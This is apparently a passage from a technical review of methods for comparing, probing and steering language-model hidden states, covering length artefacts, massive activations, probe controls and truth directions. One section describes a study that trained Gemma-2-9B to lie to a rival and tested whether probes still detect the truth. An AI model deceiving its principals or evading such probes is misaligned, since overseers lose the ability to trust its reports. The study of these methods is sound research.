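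Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the general formula and tested how much length matters in practice, using four code models and solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that such models represent other languages in a Python-like way. The usual evidence is "Python proximity", which is the similarity of Python to another language minus the average similarity of the remaining languages to that language. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure across problems. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens explained almost none of the remaining variance.

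Mitra and Kumar argue that Python looks central because its solutions have the fewest tokens, but their formula implies the opposite, because shorter texts give lower cosines. The formula does predict their finding that proximity was higher on problems whose solutions were closer in length. The study is good evidence that length distorts the measure, but it doesn't explain why Python seemed central.

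The artefact grows with anisotropy, as they also write, but only up to a moderate level, beyond which it shrinks. If the variance in the example were 0.05 instead of 4, single tokens would already have a cosine of 0.95, and going from 4 to 100 tokens would raise the cosine only from 0.988 to 0.9995. In a strongly anisotropic model, though, all cosines are so close together that even a tiny effect of length can decide which pair ranks highest.

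### The proposed alternative and its own faults

Mitra and Kumar recommend linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't average over tokens. It takes tokens that appear in both texts and puts their states into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean, as the standard definition requires, it computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

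where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

In CodeLlama-7B, length, syntax depth and shared tokens together explained 72% of the variance before switching to CKA and 13% after, and the relation with length changed sign. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA.

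Here CKA covers only the tokens that both texts contain, which may be mostly names and punctuation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few samples and many dimensions, and recommends calibrating them against chance. In Mistral-7B, the average CKA between English and French was 0.9997, which leaves almost no room for scores to differ between sentence pairs.

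Holmström and colleagues tested whether CKA predicts behaviour by fine-tuning each of their 21 models on English tasks and measuring accuracy in other languages. If a similarity measure captures how far a model shares representations between languages, it should predict this transfer. CKA correlated with transfer at only 0.14, while a measure of how often the hidden states nearest to a token's come from other languages correlated at 0.90. The models came from only five families, so the effective sample is small, but the nearest-neighbour measure also predicted transfer within families and CKA did not. For two conversations of different lengths, averaging the same number of tokens from each avoids the length problem without changing the measure.

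### Massive activations at the first token

In most current transformers, the hidden states of a few tokens contain massive activations, which are values in a few dimensions that exceed the typical size by several orders of magnitude. One such token can therefore determine an average over many tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first in a text, but rarely did so later.

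The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its state towards a particular direction $s$. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP then adds approximately $\lambda (s\cdot h)^2$ to each affected dimension, where $\lambda$ is very large, so doubling the alignment with $s$ quadruples the output. Full stops and line breaks can trigger the same process, because they also attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the trigger to a single dimension of the MLP's input, and argues that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds in only a few models.

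After this step, the states of all such tokens point in nearly the same direction. If two prompts start with the same token, its states are identical in both. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, and the first token's state has length 1,000 while the others each have length 1. The average state is then 10 units in the first token's direction plus at most 1 unit of everything else, so the averages of any two such prompts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

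In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran into this problem when comparing pairs of words. Hidden states averaged over all tokens had a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, until the first token was excluded. The first token also inflates the directness of a token-to-token path that starts there, because the path begins with an enormous step.

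Massive activations can also distort CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base and found that CKA in the middle layers was about 0.01 for the trained models but 0.81 for copies with random weights. By a nearest-neighbour measure, however, the trained models were more alike than the random copies. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the discrepancy to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models.

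Leaving out the first token makes sense when measuring how similar two texts are, but the token still has a function. Many attention heads attend heavily to it, and Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing its state during generation destroyed the model's attention for the rest of the text.

The size of massive activations is also a poor indicator of how well a model predicts text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different settings.

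| Setting | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP part | 520 | 9.8 |

The largest activation varied more than twentyfold while perplexity barely moved, so raw distances in one model family aren't comparable with those in another.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

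Even a carefully measured distance doesn't show how much a change affects the output. Doubling the length of the last layer's hidden state moves it a long way, but the final normalisation undoes the change and the prediction stays the same. Steps of equal size can also have very different effects. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a step raises the gap between their logits by 1. If the gap goes from 0 to 1, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If it goes from 5 to 6, the probability rises from 0.993 to 0.998. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is about 49 times as large in the first case.

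Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two final states should count as close if they produce similar predictions. Write $\lambda$ for the normalised final state, $\gamma_v$ for the unembedding vector of token $v$, and $A(\lambda) = \log\sum_v e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma_v}$. The KL divergence between the predictions from $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ is then

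$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\lambda\,\|\,P_{\lambda'}) = A(\lambda') - A(\lambda) - \nabla A(\lambda)\cdot(\lambda'-\lambda).$$

For a small step $\delta$, this is approximately half the variance of $\delta\cdot\gamma_v$ over tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A small step therefore changes the probabilities to the extent that it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (2026) illustrates this with two equally large changes to the same 32 logits, one of which changes the probabilities substantially while the other hardly affects them.

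The formula applies only to the final state. A step at a middle layer must pass through the remaining layers, which may amplify or remove it.

*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) tests how well the distance between hidden states tracks the difference between the predictions they produce. It compares pairs of final states from six models, each run on 1,024 passages. The correlation between cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) and the KL divergence between predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so distance accounted for about 6% to 40% of the variation in KL divergence.

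They also found middle layers in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B where the state turned towards its final direction while its Euclidean distance from the final state hardly changed. If $k$ is the state's length divided by the final state's length, and $c$ is the cosine between them, the squared distance divided by the final state's squared length is

$$k^2 + 1 - 2kc.$$

When $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and $k$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the Euclidean distance to the final state, relative to that state's norm, stays at exactly 1. A plot of Euclidean distance alone would show no progress, although the angle between the state and the final direction had fallen from about 84° to about 66°.

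### Important features with little variance

A property that strongly influences behaviour may account for very little of the variation between hidden states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each feature determined one output, and the networks reported both perfectly on new inputs.

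They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the results, reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. With a tenfold difference in variance, changing only the easy feature moves the hidden state about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far as changing only the hard one. A plot of the hidden states along the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters for the easy feature and no trace of the hard one.

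The 2024 experiments also altered the hidden states directly. Adding or subtracting the difference between a feature's two average states flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing the other answer, except when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took much smaller shifts than flipping the easy one. Judging importance by distance would therefore have missed the hard feature, even though the network used it and its output was more sensitive to a shift of a given size.

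Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two. A network can also encode a hard feature in several different ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard one. A growing difference between two training checkpoints can therefore involve a feature for which the network's outputs haven't changed.

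Transformers showed similar biases towards simple features and towards features that came earlier in their output. Such biases don't always favour the simpler feature. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

Holmström and colleagues found a comparable pattern in large language models. In the middle layers of BLOOM-7.1B, SmolLM3-3B and the Qwen3 models, two directions held 98% of the variance. A probe restricted to those two directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a state came from, while a probe on the remaining directions, which held under 2% of the variance, was 96% to 99% accurate. This shows that the remaining directions contain information about the language, not that the model uses it. But someone who analysed only the top two directions would have concluded that the languages had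 merged.

### The same outputs from different hidden states

Two networks can have very different hidden states even if their outputs are identical, so a large distance between their hidden states doesn't show that they behave differently. For example, if a network with two hidden units outputs $h_1 + h_2$, multiplying $h_1$ by 10 and reducing its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1 leaves every output unchanged but makes distances along $h_1$ ten times as long.

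In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden states but not the outputs. This leaves so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the task. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ changes the outputs but not the hidden states. They also reshaped the hidden states of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits without changing how it classified the training images.

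They then asked what would force hidden states to reflect the task. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs does so. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If random noise disturbs both weight matrices, the expected error rises with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. The most robust networks therefore have the smallest hidden states and output weights that still solve the task. Among these, the data completely determine how similar any two inputs' hidden states are. Common training methods tend to favour small weights, which may be why separately trained networks often look alike. The proof covers only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones agreed with it.

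*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from an established theorem about two language models that give identical predictions for every input. If one model's final-layer hidden states span all the dimensions, and the differences between its unembedding vectors do too, then an invertible matrix maps one model's final states to the other's, whatever the size of the weights. A linear probe can read the same information from both models, but distances between states can differ, because the matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others.

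Two versions of a model rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a small KL divergence between their predictions doesn't guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose representations no linear map could bring close together. This is possible because KL divergence gives almost no weight to very improbable tokens, whose logits can differ greatly between the models.

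Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small logit distance does guarantee similarity up to a linear map. The square of this distance, $d_{\text{logit}}^2$, is the squared difference between the models' centred logits, summed over the vocabulary and averaged over inputs. They also prove that if no token's probability falls below $\tau$ (which must be under 1/3), then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

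With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/128,000, so the factor is at least 70 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would then allow a squared logit distance of about 700,000, which makes the inequality too loose to be useful in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network on image data. The networks trained to match its logits kept more of its linearly readable concepts than those trained to minimise KL divergence.

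A good map between two models' hidden states doesn't show that the states affect the models' output in the same way. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's hidden states into another's. For three pairs of models, the correct state was the closest of 20 candidates to the translated state of a question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated states into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the text matched the original question. With Phi-3-mini as the receiver, the text matched in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from the wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, the text never matched, although the translations into Mistral had been at least as accurate.

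## Reading a concept from hidden states and steering with it

A distance between two hidden states combines differences in every dimension, so it can hide a small difference that matters. Researchers studying one concept, such as whether a statement is true, instead look for a single direction that corresponds to it. They can use this direction to read the concept and to steer the model.

### How to build a direction

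The simplest method needs two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without it. The researcher records hidden states at one layer and at comparable tokens, averages each set and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

This is a mean-difference direction. The other common method is a linear probe, which estimates the probability of the concept from a hidden state $h$:

$$P(\text{concept}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

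Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

With either method, the projection $w\cdot h/\lVert w\rVert$ reduces a hidden state to a single number. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $w$ is (2, 0). The state (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is closer to the first average's 3 than to the second's 1, and its second coordinate makes no difference. Steering adds the same vector back while the model runs:

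$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w.$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the state towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away.

The two methods can give quite different vectors, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is $c+n$ and the second is $n$, where $c$ is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The mean difference is (2, 0). But a probe can recover $c$ exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so it learns the direction (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) would also push the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept, so a vector that is excellent for reading a concept can be poor for steering with it. A standard linear classifier uses $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each set, and this equals the mean difference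 only in special cases.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem in real models, where ordinary probes relied partly on directions in the hidden states that hardly affect later layers. Restricting probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and made them much better for steering.

### Control tasks and what accuracy leaves open

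A probe may also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from hidden states (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*). Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The table shows their results for identifying parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model.

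| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is slightly more accurate than the first but no more informative. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

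Newer controls test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something besides position.

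Passing such a control still doesn't show that later layers use the information, or that adding more of it would help. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could identify failures on medical questions, but steering with a fixed vector did not correct them. The probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it ($r = -0.002$). Erasing the concept from the hidden states reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the direction was relevant. But only about 12% of the contrast used to build the vector was specific to the failure, and the rest overlapped with computation needed for the task.

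### Factuality directions over a conversation

A direction that works on short prompts may mean something different at the end of a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Google DeepMind, January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this with a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with equal numbers of true "yes" and "no" answers. They gave the model each question with "Yes" and again with "No" already filled in, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. A linear probe then learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. Filling in both answers shows how the model represents even the ones it would not choose. They summarised the results as a margin:

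$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other one. A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

In the first test, a conversation of three exchanges, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two questions with reversed answers followed. The margin on new questions became negative, as did the margin for a similar direction built from questions about ethics. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction may therefore always have represented which answer the model should give, rather than which answer is true. The two are nearly always the same outside games like this. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe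 on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, all labelled by truth.

They used this more robust direction to examine two longer conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both. For questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the margin went from positive to negative, and the model's answers changed in a similar way.

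| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe still separated general facts after these conversations, which made them more likely to find that general facts remained separable. But the results had the same ordering at every layer they analysed, and the reversal appeared across the layers where factuality was readable, starting about a third of the way through the model.

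The margin reversed in a replayed conversation about consciousness that Gemma had not written, and it changed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly undid the change.

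Fictional stories had a much weaker effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions on that subject hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma gaining consciousness, but far less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the role the model has apparently played matters more than the content alone. But the stories and conversations made different claims, so presenting the same claims in both formats would be a better test.

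The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so there was no baseline for the other tests. The study covered few conversations. It also recorded the hidden states after the answer was in place, so those states can't have caused it.

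### Two readings of a moved projection

When a projection reverses, the model's state may have changed, so that it now represents "Yes, I have subjective experiences" the way it used to represent true statements. Or the direction's meaning may have changed, so that it still separates two kinds of answer, but not true from false.

The direction might, for example, track what the assistant in a given conversation would say, which in most conversations is the truth. The assistant in the chakras conversation would still say that sound can't travel through a vacuum, but it would make false claims about chakras. A direction that tracked the assistant's likely answers would therefore produce the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found. Training on opposite-day examples rules out one way of confusing truth with expected answers, but not all of them. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a role-play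 explanation and avoid the word "belief".

In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe was trained on the first turn of a conversation and not retrained. Its output also changed with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept in later turns, which is consistent with either interpretation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's training data can leave it unclear what the probe detects. In a game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these trials could have learned to detect either. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe that scores an AUROC of $a$ as a detector of the true bit must score $1-a$ as a detector of the required answer.

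Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial tested. A probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials, far below chance. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still readable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. Because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

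Researchers comparing several conditions must also choose between keeping one probe frozen and training a new one for each condition. Jayabahu tried both on instructed Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts. Newly trained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. With one prompt, both probes were perfect on ally trials, yet on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. But when the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, probes trained on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while newly trained ones reached 1.000. Researchers could test whether the true answers were still readable in the chakras conversation by training a new probe there, on statements where the truth differs from what the assistant would say.

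A prompt's format alone can shift a projection. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that putting statements into a chat template changed the offset of a truth probe's readings but not the direction that separated true from false. A uniform shift like this would affect a before-and-after comparison of one statement's projection, but it cancels out in the margin of Lampinen and colleagues, which compares two answers in the same context. The layer also matters, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions in early layers may partly reflect surface features, such as whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

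Steering gives some evidence that a direction's role can change. Lampinen and colleagues built another direction from hidden states just before the answer, where an intervention can still affect it. Without a conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as with no conversation. This direction came from a different token than the factuality direction, so the result doesn't settle which interpretation explains the reversed margins.

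### A readable direction that did not change wagers

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, May 2026) tested whether a readable direction influences a model's choices. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after they have realised the loss. Walsh and Barkett looked for a representation of this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They built a mean-difference direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, each describing an outcome once as open and once as settled. The settled version had the higher projection in 91% of new pairs and in 81% of pairs that also asked for a decision.

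The decision was how much to wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs (CHF). Across all prompts, each one-standard-deviation increase in the projection was associated with a wager 84 CHF larger. But the prompts also differed in subject, the amount at stake and whether the outcome was a gain or a loss. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for these and other differences, the figure fell to 5 CHF and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in wager was only 0.07.

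The regression's controls included whether the outcome was open or settled, which is what the direction is supposed to represent. If settling an outcome changed every wager by the same amount, the regression would attribute that effect to the control, and the correlation within pairs would not detect it either. The steering test is therefore more important.

Walsh and Barkett steered the model in both directions on 648 prompts and compared its wagers with those it made without steering. About 475 prompts gave usable pairs of answers at each strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 CHF at every strength, including the one that pushed in the opposite direction. The median change was always zero.

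The push may have been too weak. They argue against this because the negative push would then have produced at least some movement the other way, but a push that is too weak would have no reliable effect in either direction. In a further test, the model had to classify each outcome as settled or open, and steering at a strength of 100 raised the share it called settled only from 14% to 20%. That test used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering barely changes the model's judgement of whether an outcome is settled, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence about whether wagers depend on that judgement. Models given the prompts without steering also didn't clearly show the human pattern, so there may have been little effect for steering to reproduce.

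### Readable early in training, but rarely effective

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) followed reading and steering through training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, testing each at eight checkpoints on four kinds of short task. A probe for the correct answer had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. The 12-billion-parameter model's own outputs scored 0.524 early on, close to guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. This is good evidence that information can be readable from hidden states without affecting the output.

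For steering, Xun scaled each probe's direction to length 1 and added it at one layer. The outcome was the change $e$ in the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest other logit. Xun compared it with changes from random directions of the same length:

$$z = \frac{e-\mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}.$$

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, $z$ was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. In four of the other five, the probe's direction moved the output away from the correct answer, and in one it moved the output towards it. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so these five may not mean much.

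The null results could have several explanations other than the model not using the direction. Early in training, the models could barely do the tasks, so the later layers may not have learned to use the information yet. The relative strength of a push of length 1 also changed during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden states' component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, so the push went from about 26 times that component to less than half of it. But Xun found no effect at any strength tested and concludes that the strength of the push doesn't explain the null results.

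Measurement was also less precise in larger models. The largest effect in any model was 0.016, but the noise level in the two largest models was 0.029 and 0.033, so the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of that size in them. Xun reports that the effect of steering stayed below 0.11% of the hidden states' component along the direction, and takes this as a sign that the later layers fail to keep up with the representation. But that component grew by as much as 57-fold during training, so the percentage would have fallen even if the effect had stayed constant.

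The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, and Xun steered only one layer at a time. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 found smaller effects in the same direction, which counted as weak support under the rules Xun had set in advance.

### Directions that changed answers and choices

Steering with other directions has changed models' behaviour. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, an ICML workshop paper, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They then computed a direction by subtracting the average state for prompts the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it went on to answer "yes". The order of the two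 options was random, so the direction could not just represent option A or B.

| Task | AUROC for the final answer, across five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

Prediction was weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This makes sense if the models work out those answers while writing.

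Cox and colleagues then added the direction at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random perpendicular vectors of the same length. The abstract listed by the conference for *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that over 50% of answers flipped. At high strengths, the random vectors also flipped close to half the answers, as expected if the model had started guessing, so the 50% figure needs to be compared with theirs.

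The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. Cox and colleagues take the false but coherent arguments as evidence that steering did not simply damage the model's reasoning. But the language model that graded a sample of 200 steered answers classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Damage may therefore explain a large part of the effect.

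They also added the vector while the model was writing its final answer, so steering may have directly favoured "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the answer would show whether the effect came through the reasoning. Steering also failed on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. On anachronisms, the direction predicted the model's answers with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed them little more than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on the reasoning they write.

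Kocielnik, Song and colleagues also studied risk in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), so their study is a useful comparison with the wager experiment. They steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two games in which each further step increases both the reward and the risk of losing it. They derived some steering directions from the model's own choices in a game and others from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities.

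| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour in the games | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people or personalities | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

A change counted here only if it was far larger than those caused by random directions. The directions from the model's own choices had large effects, but only 7% of the effect remained on the other game. They seem to control decisions in one game rather than a general willingness to take risks. The directions from instructions depended heavily on words about quantity. Removing these and other superficial cues left 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the directions from choices.

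### What separates the cases

One difference is what each direction represents. Cox and colleagues built theirs from the answers the model went on to give, and the most effective directions for risk came from the model's own choices. Walsh and Barkett built theirs from a property of the situation, which the model may represent without using it to set a wager. Xun trained probes to predict the correct answer, which the early models couldn't yet produce. Jayabahu's results are consistent with this difference. In a model told to lie to rivals, the probe trained on ally trials was the worse detector of the truth. Yet when the bit was 1, steering with that probe at one layer varied the rate of true answers from 16% to 93%, while steering with the better detector varied it from 37% to 52%.

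Directions built from a model's outputs are more likely to change those outputs, but they explain less. If a direction represents little more than "about to answer yes", showing that it produces "yes" doesn't show why the model reached that answer. Even these directions may fail to change the output, as the result for GPT-OSS 20B shows.

The studies also differed in the strength of their pushes, which they measured in different units. Cox and colleagues' smallest push was twice the difference between the two average states. Walsh and Barkett's largest push was 150, while the average gap in projection was 417 for their training pairs and 137 for their decision pairs. If the push and the gaps are in the same units, which Walsh and Barkett don't state, their largest push was about a third of the first gap and slightly more than the second. Cox and colleagues' push could also act over many tokens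 of reasoning, whereas the wager task required only two numbers.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit from August 2026, shows how units can create a false result. They steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris and measured whether related words became more likely. Using raw mean-difference vectors at one fixed strength, the effect seemed to grow with model size in the Qwen3 family. But the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length across those models, so the same setting gave each model a different dose. They therefore set the push to a chosen fraction $c$ of the hidden state's length:

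$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the mean-difference vector. They also chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and measured the effect on the rest. Steering then worked at every size, with no significant trend, though the data could not exclude a moderate rise. The apparent growth had depended on the raw units, the fixed setting and the way they measured the outcome together, and correcting any one of these removed it.

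In the audit, the effect grew with steering strength up to a peak, then fell as steering began to degrade the model's output. The layer also mattered. With a layer two-thirds of the way up and one fixed strength, between 25% and 88% of concepts in the Qwen3 models passed all the checks. Choosing the settings on other concepts, which usually put the layer about four-fifths of the way up, raised this to between 71% and 100%. A null result at a single layer and strength is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

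Pushes of equal length may not disturb each model equally, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Kocielnik and colleagues instead measured strength in standard deviations of the hidden states' projections onto the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at strengths that cause the same average KL divergence on neutral text, although these may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task itself.

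It also helps to check that a push has changed the probe's own reading. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusted the strength for each layer until the probe was almost certain that the concept was present or absent. The median strength needed ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across settings, but some cases needed up to 249, and changing the reading did not guarantee the intended output. A push that changes neither the reading nor the behaviour may be too weak. A push that changes only the reading is better evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the direction, at least at that layer.

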